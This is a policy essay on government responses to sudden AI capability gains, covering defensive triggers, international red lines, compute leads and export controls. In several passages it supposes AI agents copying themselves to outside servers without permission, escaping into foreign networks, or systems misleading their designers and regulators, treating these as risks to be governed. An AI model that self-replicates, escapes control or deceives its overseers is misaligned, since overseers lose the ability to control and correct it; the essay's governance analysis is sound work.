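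*Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) offers governments a structured way to choose a response to AI systems that can plan and carry out cyberattacks. Its guiding questions cover work with private companies, diplomacy, law enforcement, finance, commerce, the armed forces and intelligence. It also recommends more war games, more AI experts in government, stronger infrastructure and careful use of AI in cyber defence. Ministers who first considered the guiding questions during a crisis would need time to answer them, but they could answer many beforehand and write the answers into a trigger. For example, a finance ministry might decide in advance what evidence it would need before imposing sanctions on a foreign developer, and draft the order.

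### The triggers that governments have now

The nearest American equivalent is the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which covers early access to models with advanced cyber skills. Its trigger depends on a model's capability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model has met it. The order explicitly rules out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence for new models. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the administration finished the detailed framework by the beginning of August but has not published it, and neither the government nor the companies have to reveal who took part.

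The order is a poor defence against a rival's model. People familiar with the vetting told Politico that it would cover only American developers' leading products, as Semafor's *View* notes. The agency could presumably run its classified tests on a Chinese open-weight model, but the order sets out no response to the result.

Other laws use training compute as the trigger. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer that wants to offer such a model in the EU, even from abroad, must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶. Compute is easier to measure than capability, but a software-driven jump makes it the least reliable measure. If a new training method is ten times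 as efficient, a model that would have needed five times the European threshold needs only half of it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, which partly solves this problem if somebody notices the model in time.

China's 2023 rules for generative AI require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. Britain has no general law on frontier AI, and the government's September 2026 update on AI policy listed no bill to create one. All of these rules regulate developers, and none commits a government to strengthen its own defences when a rival's model becomes dangerous. The trigger in the water example would therefore be a new kind of rule.

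### Do advance promises hold?

AI companies have made the most detailed promises of this kind, and their record gives some idea of what happens when a threshold is reached. In a 2024 policy described in Karnofsky's Carnegie primer, Anthropic promised to pause deployment and development as needed to keep its safeguards adequate. It replaced that policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

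OpenAI's 2024 policy divided dangerous capabilities into four levels, with Critical the highest. The company could develop a model further only if its risk, after safeguards, was High or below. A 2025 revision shifted the emphasis for Critical models to adequate safeguards during development. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber skills in February 2026, which it described as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out the Critical level for an unreleased model, Astra, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. It named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September and began releasing it to selected customers two days later, but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

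The August decision is good evidence for triggers because OpenAI acted on a serious doubt without waiting for proof. The September release is harder to judge. The safeguards may have reduced the risk enough to satisfy even the 2024 rule, but outsiders have to rely heavily on the company's judgement. Either way, "critical" had come to mean that OpenAI would handle a model with special care, whereas many readers of the original policy would have expected work to stop.

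Both companies kept the parts of their policies that require testing and protection but weakened the part that might have stopped them. The pressure to weaken it was foreseeable. Painter recalls that METR's early proposal included an escape clause for a developer who thinks others have already made the world so dangerous that stopping would only add to the risk. That developer could continue but would have to warn the authorities and call for state intervention. Painter also observes that questions about this situation became more common after DeepSeek's success.

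A state's defensive trigger should be easier to keep than a company's promise to pause, because a company that stops training a model loses ground to its competitors, while a government that repairs its water networks loses no ground to China. The failure of Anthropic's pledge is therefore stronger evidence against promises of self-restraint than against triggers in general. In Painter's experience, companies' promises also led them to hire more security and safety staff before any threshold was reached, because managers could see that a shortage might one day delay a product. A power company that knew exactly what it would have to do within ten days of an alarm would have a similar reason to train staff now, so the trigger would shorten preparation time as well as decision time.

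However, governments also face pressure to weaken their rules. A company that must disconnect its equipment loses money, so it will ask for a higher threshold. National politics can also weaken a rule before it takes effect. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* attributes the shorter period of early access in the final American order to a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

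A good rule can't stop a determined government from reinterpreting its own threshold, but it can make this slower and more visible. It can have one body set the standard and another judge the result, and it can require ministers to explain in writing why they did not act. Painter wants outside experts to check whether a company's tests establish what its model can't do, since a long report that nobody examines does little to discipline the company. A government laboratory's tests need the same check. Discretion without a published rule is worse than a rule that can be reinterpreted. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that American restrictions in June shut down Anthropic's newest models for 19 days, when the government had published no criteria for its decisions. Companies that relied on those models could not predict when the shutdown would begin or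 end.

### Staying just below the threshold

Publishing a threshold can also help a rival evade it. A foreign developer could train its public model to fail the known tests, or release a version that scores just below the threshold and keep the stronger one for its government. The House committees warn that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave.

De Mooy offers a partial answer from export control. For decades, the United States published the strength of encryption that brought a product under its rules but kept its assessment methods classified. A government could announce that it will respond to any model that can shut down a water supply, but keep the replica networks secret and change them often. Testers could also raise the alert if several models in a row scored just below the threshold.

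If a rival weakens its public model to stay below the threshold, the defender still benefits, because criminals and smaller states that rely on published weights get a less capable tool. The stronger version the rival keeps private remains dangerous, and only a trigger based on incidents would cover it. A rival might also publish models that look dangerous so that other countries exhaust their resources responding to false alarms, which is a good reason to keep the first response small enough to repeat many times.

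### Automatic responses and escalation

The most serious danger is that a rule could take a country into war before anyone has thought about it. In 1914, German planners treated Russian mobilisation as the signal to attack France through Belgium, which left diplomats only days to settle a quarrel that had begun in the Balkans. A rule requiring a cyberattack on Chinese data centres after a bad test result would be much worse, because nearly three-quarters of first alarms would be false on the figures above.

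Automatic action is much safer when it is brief and affects only the country that takes it. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent in a day. This happened four times in March 2020, and nobody had to decide first whether the panic was justified. Closing remote access to water pumps is more like a trading halt than a mobilisation. Ministers should still decide on sanctions, retaliation and anything else aimed at another country, and the automatic measures give them time to do so.

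Defensive measures can still alarm a rival. If a country suddenly disconnects its power stations and sends extra crews to its substations, foreign intelligence officers may conclude that it is about to attack somebody and expects retaliation. A government can reduce this risk by publishing the domestic steps in advance and practising them every year, so that a real alert looks familiar to its rival.

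## The case for international red lines

A trigger binds only the state that adopts it, so it cannot stop a foreign laboratory from building anything. Supporters of international red lines, which would bind several states, hope they will prevent the most dangerous systems from being built.

A red line does not depend on a forecast, which makes it attractive to a government that cannot predict foreign progress. States agree now on what nobody may build or do, so if somebody breaks the agreement in 2027 or 2040, the other signatories already know what the breach means and how they promised to respond. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, argued that uncertainty about AI's future was a reason for precaution and for agreeing on which risks are intolerable. In 2025, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety argued that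 countries with different plans for AI should at least agree on what to forbid, according to HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025).

An agreement could also shorten decision time (D), because ministers would not have to debate whether the rival had done something unacceptable. But it would not guarantee that anybody notices a breach. If a rival crosses the line in secret, warning time (W) is as short as it would have been without a treaty. The defender may even be worse off if it relied on the rival's promise and spent less on its own protection.

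### What the proposals would forbid

The best-known list of red lines comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, agreed in Beijing in March 2024, has five. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help, or to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm. None should "unduly increase its power and influence", or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. The fifth line forbids systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about the other four.

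The scientists want governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds. Access to global markets would depend on whether a country's rules met a common standard, and developers would have to show that their systems would not cross a red line. At their next meeting, in Venice, the scientists added a plan for national safety authorities to prepare together for emergencies (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, 2024).

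The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asks governments to agree on red lines, with working enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. The Chinese AI company Z.ai has signed too. The campaign gives examples but does not endorse any specific red line, which probably made it easier to sign.

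Its organisers say that the same six areas of risk came up independently at each of their workshops. But people can agree that cyberattacks belong on the list without agreeing on what to ban, so this is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), which covers one of these meetings, notes that participants did not fully agree on its specific red lines.

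In late 2024 the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training on their territory once AI came too close to escaping human control. Public AI safety institutes would decide when that point had come. A developer could still build a more general system if it showed that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002 percent a year, which the proposal describes as the accepted standard for nuclear reactors.

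Nobody knows how to measure whether an AI system would cause an accident less than once in 50,000 years of operation. Showing this with 95 percent confidence from experience alone would take about 150,000 years of operation without an accident. The nuclear industry doesn't have that much experience either, so its engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, but AI developers have no comparable figures.

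Although red lines need no forecast of when a rival will make a breakthrough, they do need some forecast of the technology, because their drafters have to guess which capabilities will still be out of reach when a treaty takes effect. The Beijing scientists drew their line on cyberattacks in March 2024. Two years later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed both of the British government's simulated attacks, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Global Call's examples include a ban on the uncontrolled release of agents that find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them. Anthropic's long list of unrepaired flaws suggests that at least the finding is already faster than the patching.

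### Uses, behaviour and capabilities

A limit on use bars people from doing certain things with AI, such as letting it decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Behaviour is what a system does, and capability is what it could do if somebody instructed or allowed it to. The Global Call treats behaviour and capability as one category, but outsiders would need different evidence for each.

| Limit | Example | What an outsider could check |
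|---|---|---|
| Use | AI never decides to launch a nuclear weapon | Very little, because the software is part of a secret command system |
| Use | No government uses AI to give its citizens social scores | A good deal, because citizens would feel the effects |
| Behaviour | No system copies itself to other computers without permission | Copies that reach somebody else's network, but not copies that stay inside the laboratory |
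| Capability | No system can carry out a serious cyberattack on its own | A published model's skills, through testing; an unreleased model's only with access from its developer |

A capability limit would protect best against a software-driven jump, since it would apply before anyone used the new system. It is also the hardest limit to verify, because a rival is most likely to hide the model that exceeds it. It would restrict defenders too, since a ban on systems that can carry out serious cyberattacks might cover Mythos Preview, which Mozilla used to repair its browser. Limits on use avoid that problem, but a state can break them within minutes of deciding to.

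### A ban on unauthorised replication

Both lists restrict self-replication, but they differ on how much human involvement they require. The Beijing scientists wanted no system to be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The Global Call's version covers systems capable of "replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization", and does not mention assistance. If a laboratory director approves a project and AI agents then design a better model without human help, the project breaches the Beijing line but arguably not the Global Call's. Under the Global Call's wording, a state could therefore legally pursue a software-driven jump in AI capabilities if an official signed the order.

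Even the ban on copying is hard to apply to a capability. An agent that runs an open-weight model on its owner's machine may be able to copy the weights with ordinary commands. A strict ban on that ability could outlaw systems people already use, so a practical rule would have to forbid the act of copying.

Suppose an agent in training at a Chinese company copies itself to a rented server in Singapore without being told to. This is a breach under either wording. The server's owner might notice the unexplained activity and save the files. If the company had published the model, investigators could match the files to it. Otherwise, they would probably need the company to help identify the model, and they would need the company's internal records to learn whether an employee had given permission.

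Suppose a military unit orders an AI model to spread through a foreign country's power companies. A ban on unauthorised replication would not apply, because a human authorised the copying, even though the harm could be much greater than from an accidental escape. The government responsible might also claim that the model had escaped by accident. A rule on replication therefore mainly protects against accidents, and states would need a separate limit on use to cover deliberate attacks.

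The proposals include little about what should happen in the hours after a breach. Excluding a company from foreign markets might punish it, but would be too slow to stop a spreading program. A more useful agreement might require the country where the model originated to report the escape within 24 hours, share digital fingerprints of the files so others could find copies, and keep the original switched off until investigators knew how the model escaped. Other countries would remove copies from their own networks. Governments could take all these steps before anyone had proved who was to blame.

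### Two treaties from 1972

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed two arms control agreements that it later broke. Other countries discovered one violation quickly and took much longer to understand the other.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited defences against nuclear missiles. Each side could build new early-warning radars only along the edge of its territory, facing outward. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia and facing across Soviet territory. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space. But because the rule covered the radar's position and direction, Washington could show a breach without proving what the radar was for. The United States later said it would not conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the Soviet Union corrected the violation. In 1989 Moscow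 admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar.

The Biological Weapons Convention banned the development and possession of germ weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty, yet expanded a secret programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that looked civilian. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found that plausible. Other states could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

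The radar rule worked as a tripwire because it covered something satellites could see, though it still took six years to get an admission. AI research is much more like the biological programme. The same people and buildings can do both permitted and forbidden work, and if an accident exposes some of the forbidden work, outsiders may misread it. States could agree to limit something more visible, such as the size of data centres, but a jump in AI capability driven by software might not require larger ones.

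The organisers of the Global Call cite the Biological Weapons Convention as evidence that rivals can cooperate despite deep distrust. It shows that rivals can sign a treaty, but not that they will obey it, since the Soviet Union violated it. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better example for supporters because it has inspectors, who have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stocks. But inspectors can only count the stocks they know about. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stocks, yet international investigators found that its forces used sarin again in 2017.

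### Who would enforce a red line?

A state tempted to cheat weighs the advantage against the penalty and the chance of being caught. If a secret AI system is worth $50 billion to it and sanctions would cost it $200 billion, it can expect to gain by cheating whenever the chance of discovery is below 25 percent. A harsher penalty lowers that threshold only if other states would impose it.

The Global Call's organisers propose a treaty to set common rules, national regulators to license advanced systems and punish companies, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to check compliance. This could work well against a company that ignores its government. It is much less convincing against a government that orders a breach, because a regulator is unlikely to punish its own country's army, and both the United States and China can veto action in the Security Council.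 Compliance would also be harder to check than under nuclear agreements, because nuclear inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium, whereas an AI inspector would need access to code and records that a state could keep elsewhere.

A better answer from supporters is that states would respect some red lines out of self-interest. A state that builds an AI system it cannot control may be the first victim, so it has a reason to respect a red line on loss of control even if nobody monitors compliance. That reason disappears if its leaders think they can control the system, and it hardly applies to a new cyber weapon, which is valuable because rivals lack it. Red lines therefore look more promising for dangers that every government fears than for capabilities that would give one government an advantage.

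Critics also object to the wording. Futurism called one IDAIS statement "relatively vague" about what the risks are, and terms like "unduly" and "substantially" would invite legal disputes. The campaign replies that scientists and diplomats should work out the definitions together. That is reasonable for a call to open negotiations, but until they finish, the red lines lack their main advantage, which is agreement on what counts as a breach.

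### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In 2024 the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to start new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reports that former American officials think such talks would also help Washington learn about China's advances and weaknesses. If the officials are right, talks could improve warning even without producing a treaty.

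After another summit in September, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange by November, while China called them the "AI Dialogue" and said the exchange would take place in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested the talks might cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The channel had no start date, and InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would share.

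It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said the presidents' next meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their governments may count that as the exchange. But Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions no session of the dialogue. Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks and for keeping AI under human control.

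The next day Bessent announced something closer to a red line. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports him saying the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. "Involvement" could also mean very little, since an officer who approves a machine's plan after ten seconds is involved in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

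Neither the US nor the Chinese government has accepted a general limit on what it may build. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said that he and Xi both wanted regulations. Even the Global Call's organisers would settle for a UN resolution or a joint ministerial statement by the end of 2026 that allowed negotiations to begin.

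The incident channel could be useful much sooner. If an American company's agent escaped into a Chinese bank's network, a prompt call from Washington might persuade Beijing that it was not under attack. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before such a crisis. Beijing would have more reason to believe the call if officials had already exchanged accurate reports about smaller accidents. The channel would not warn either side of a breakthrough the other wanted to hide.

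## The case for a lead in computing power as a hedge

A state can build a lead in computing power without its rivals' agreement, whereas a red line protects it only if rivals respect it. Supporters of this hedge accept that a rival may find a better algorithm first, without warning. They argue that a state with far more compute can adopt the algorithm soon after learning of it, run it at larger scale and regain the lead in AI.

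Some of the best-known supporters of a lead in computing power defend American limits on chip exports to China. About a week after DeepSeek released R1, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that American and Chinese laboratories would soon apply DeepSeek's efficiency gains to training runs costing billions of dollars. In his view, laboratories spend such savings on better models, so a cheaper method makes chips more valuable. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and has a commercial interest in the controls. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones that year. He thought this mattered less than total compute, which determines how many AI "virtual employees" a country can put to work.

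The theory behind both arguments predates R1. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance. For example, training a program to recognise images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets everyone get more from the same budget, so the biggest spenders move ahead again as others reach their old level.

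### What a tenfold discovery would change

The hedge depends on effective compute (E), the product of physical compute (C) and algorithmic efficiency (A):

**E = C × A**

Suppose the leader has eight units of compute, the rival has one, and both start with algorithms of efficiency 1. The rival then finds a method that is ten times as efficient.

| Stage | Leader's E | Rival's E | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
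| Before the discovery | 8 × 1 = 8 | 1 × 1 = 1 | Leader, by 8 times |
| The rival uses the new method | 8 × 1 = 8 | 1 × 10 = 10 | Rival, by 1.25 times |
| The leader builds a version half as good | 8 × 5 = 40 | 1 × 10 = 10 | Leader, by 4 times |
| The leader copies the method fully | 8 × 10 = 80 | 1 × 10 = 10 | Leader, by 8 times |

The leader benefits from its compute even before it copies anything. If the two states had equal compute, the same discovery would put the rival ten times ahead instead of 1.25 times. This part of the hedge requires no decision or preparation, so it works even when warning time (W) is zero. Amodei suggests that spending ten times as much on training may raise a model's skill from that of an undergraduate to that of someone with a doctorate. By that standard, a 25 percent lead would be hard to notice.

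A rival with one-eighth of the leader's compute can overtake the leader only if its discoveries make that compute more than eight times as effective. Amodei reports that every leading company regularly finds improvements, often of about 1.2 times, sometimes about twofold, and occasionally about tenfold. Only the rare tenfold improvements would be enough by themselves. But gains multiply, so a rival that kept three twofold improvements secret would match the leader (2 × 2 × 2 = 8).

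The formula treats capability as one number, which hides some of the danger. Amodei calls such figures "a crude average", because models have different strengths. A rival's new method might make its AI a hundred times more efficient at breaking codes and no better at anything else. A modest overall lead for the rival could then hide a very large lead in the one skill that matters.

### How long copying takes

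Every row of the table after the second depends on how quickly the leader can copy a new method. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek matched it with R1 about four months later. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, describes an older case in which a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. Epoch AI also notes that even a company that understood a new method immediately might need about three months for a new training run.

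Reasoning may have been unusually easy to copy. Amodei explains that developers had only just begun to spend money on training models to reason, so an extra million dollars bought huge gains and several companies could afford to compete. He expected that to end as spending rose. Epoch AI roughly estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used.

In both cases the copiers also had a published result to aim for. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, since once somebody has run it, others know it can be done. Competitors would not get that encouragement from a secret military project. Pilz and colleagues observe that leading developers had already stopped publishing most of their methods by 2023, so advances spread mainly through leaks, staff who changed employers, and independent discovery. Staff at a military laboratory are unlikely to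 take jobs with a foreign competitor.

Cryptography shows how long independent discovery can take. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a form of encryption that three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found independently in 1977. GCHQ did not reveal his work until 1997. By 1974 IBM's cryptographers knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers that academics did not publish until around 1990. Far more people now work on AI than worked on cryptography in the 1970s, so independent discovery should be faster, but there is no guarantee that it will take only months.

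If the leader never learns the method, it has to rely on ordinary progress, and estimates of its pace vary widely. A 2020 paper by Amodei's team put the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency at about 1.68 times. Pilz and colleagues cite later work showing that the computing needed for a fixed level of accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months, a gain of about 2.5 times a year. Amodei's guess in January 2025 was about 4 times a year. A tenfold gain takes nearly four and a half years at the slowest of these rates and about 20 months at the fastest.

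The leader in the table needs to improve by a factor of 1.25 to match its rival, much less than tenfold. That would take about five months at the slowest rate and two at the fastest if the rival stopped improving. If both keep improving at the same rate, the rival stays 25 percent ahead until the leader finds the method or buys more chips.

The leader in computing power has advantages in the search for new ideas. Epoch AI reports that laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments, and a company with more compute can test more ideas. Companies would start copying a visible breakthrough without waiting for ministers, so the government's decision time (D) would hardly matter. It would matter more for a secret breakthrough, because a government that learned of it from a spy would have to decide how much to tell its companies.

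### How large the American lead is

The eightfold lead in the example is plausible, but published estimates range from about threefold to about fourteenfold, mainly because they count different things. Epoch AI measured the performance of large clusters of AI chips in each country in May 2025. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected the number of chips at the end of that year, without adjusting for American chips' higher quality. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) looked at ownership and left out chips that Chinese companies had smuggled in or rented abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to include both, and converted everything into equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

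| Estimate | China | United States | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, number of chips | 4.6 million | 14.3 million | 3 |
| Epoch AI, large clusters | 15% of the world's | About 75% | 5 |
| ChinaTalk, all access | 2.8 million H100-equivalents | At most 17.2 million | 6 |
| RAND, total capacity | 12% | 77% | 6 |
| Epoch AI, ownership | Just over 5% | Over 70%, for five companies | 14 |

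RAND puts the lead at "roughly 10 times", though the figures in its own chart give a ratio of about six. ChinaTalk's estimate is the most useful here, because a rival can train a dangerous model on rented or smuggled chips. But it is very uncertain: ChinaTalk is 90 percent confident that China has between 1.8 and 4.8 million H100-equivalents. If the United States had all the rest of the world's compute, its lead would be between threefold and tenfold. If the lead were threefold, China could overtake it with a discovery that cut the compute it needs to a quarter.

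About a million of China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents are in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to cut off this access. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). TechCrunch calculated that this limit equals about 750 H100s, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the rule cut off all of China's rented compute and American companies took it over, ChinaTalk's ratio would rise from about six to about ten.

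However, American policy on chips has changed direction several times. In January 2026 the government began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, which it had previously presumed it would refuse. By May it had approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), though the records do not show how many arrived. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping these older chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in one quarter. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Those chips alone would add about a fifth to ChinaTalk's total for China.

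Enforcement has also failed. Heim describes how the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about three million chip components for Huawei through a proxy company, which gave China the equivalent of about a million H100s. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025. In January 2025 Amodei thought well-enforced controls could stop China from getting millions of chips. If ChinaTalk is right, China already has access to the equivalent of millions, although they are spread across many companies and several countries.

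Export controls might make a software-driven jump more likely. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argues that scarcity pushes Chinese companies to develop very efficient training methods. Epoch AI agrees that shortages may encourage risky ideas, since a failed experiment costs more on a huge training run than on a small one, but it notes that OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, developed reasoning models and the Transformer, the design behind most language models. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) notes that DeepSeek had 10,000 advanced chips before the controls began, and that its founder called the chip embargo the company's main constraint. Controls probably reduce how many discoveries China makes, but they may push its researchers towards the unusual ones that outsiders are least likely to anticipate.

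### Where more compute does not help

Regaining the lead is useful only if being ahead protects people. Hampton (2025), in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*, observes that the value of export controls depends on whether relative or absolute capability matters. If two AI systems bid against each other in a financial market, the better one wins. But a system that can design a dangerous virus remains dangerous even when somebody else has a better one. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Such models can also be small. The first AlphaFold needed about a thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

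Some tasks also have a ceiling, near which more compute adds almost nothing. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, which leaves little room to improve. In a military setting, a rival might learn to break a cipher that the leader uses. The leader may soon be able to break the same cipher eight times as fast, but its own messages will still be exposed until it replaces the cipher. In cyber defence, extra compute can run more copies of a model to search for flaws, but it does little for a volunteer who has hundreds of reports to check.

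The new method may work differently at larger scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) distinguishes improvements that need a lot of compute from those that help even very small models, such as layer normalisation, which keeps the values inside a network in a steady range. The first kind favours the leader. Suppose the leader starts eight times ahead and the method gives the rival a tenfold gain. If the leader gained twentyfold, it would be 16 times ahead, but if it gained only threefold, its lead would shrink to 2.4 times. If the method stopped working on large models, the leader would have to find out why, which could take longer than copying it did.

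Harm may also come before the leader catches up. In the hypothetical case at the start, a government recognised a rival's new capability on day 60 and suffered the first attack on day 90. If it then needed four to seven months to copy the method, as with R1 and AlphaFold 2, it would catch up between day 180 and day 270. The rival would have three to six months after the first attack to use its advantage. More compute helps the defender in a long contest, but the defender would have to rely on standing defences during those months.

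Only part of a country's compute is available for any one purpose. In 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and used roughly half of them to serve customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. That left about 850,000 for research. China had roughly 1.8 million within its borders, according to ChinaTalk's figures, so a Chinese project that could use all of them would have about twice as much compute as OpenAI's researchers. Beijing would struggle to pool the chips quickly, because they are of many types and already have users. At present, American companies are ahead when companies are compared individually. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

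In the example, suppose four American companies each have two of the leader's eight units and use half of them for customers. The rival puts its single unit into a secret project and finds a method that makes it ten times as effective as any of the four. When the companies copy the method, each only catches up with the rival. To recover a fourfold lead, the government would have to combine their research, and to recover the full eightfold lead, it would also have to take compute away from customers. Those customers would include hospitals, and power companies using AI to repair their software. A government relying on this hedge should agree with the cloud companies beforehand which work stops first and who pays for it.

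### States with less compute

Germany, Japan and France have only a small share of the world's AI compute. Suppose a rival discovered a method that made compute ten times as effective. A state with a tenth of the rival's compute that copied the method would only reach the level the rival had before the discovery. That might still help the state find flaws in its own networks, but it would remain behind the rival. Such a state can rent compute or rely on an ally to copy the method, though the ally may serve its own users first. It can also run published models, which takes far less compute than training them.

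If an American company made the tenfold discovery instead, it would have 80 times China's effective compute. Once China copied the method, the American lead would return to the original eight times. Chinese companies can narrow the gap by training on the answers of American models. Epoch AI thinks this may reduce the compute they need by several times, but probably not ten times, and American companies could keep their best models to themselves. China can make more of its own chips, but Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* identifies manufacturing and unreliable software as major obstacles. Heim estimates that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's best chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s.

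This imbalance can make a Chinese breakthrough more dangerous in the short term. A government that expects to lose its advantage within months has a reason to use it quickly, or to attack the data centres that would let its rival catch up. Amodei hopes the United States and its allies can turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI may help build better AI. He also writes that everyone should share the benefits of powerful AI, and that he aims to keep authoritarian governments from gaining military dominance. Chinese leaders may doubt this assurance, and the larger the American lead in compute, the less they could expect to gain by waiting.

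## Whether governments act on the warnings they get

Warning time (W) begins when someone in authority accepts that a rival has made a breakthrough, because the government can copy the rival's method or order emergency repairs only after that. If an analyst reports a dangerous new Chinese model on day 10 but the minister does not believe it until day 60, the government has wasted 50 days of notice.

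Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, uses a list of four steps, drawn up by the scholar Thomas Mahnken, that lead from an enemy's move to a useful response. An intelligence service has to notice the move, and its analysts have to understand it. Leaders then have to decide to act, and they have to choose the right action. Better intelligence mainly improves the first two steps, so its value depends on how often leaders manage the other two. Roughly,

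**chance of a timely response = q × a**

where q is the chance that a correct warning arrives in time and a is the chance that leaders respond well to it. The table uses invented figures.

| | Leaders respond well to 20% of warnings | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct warning arrives 30% of the time | 6% | 18% | 27% |
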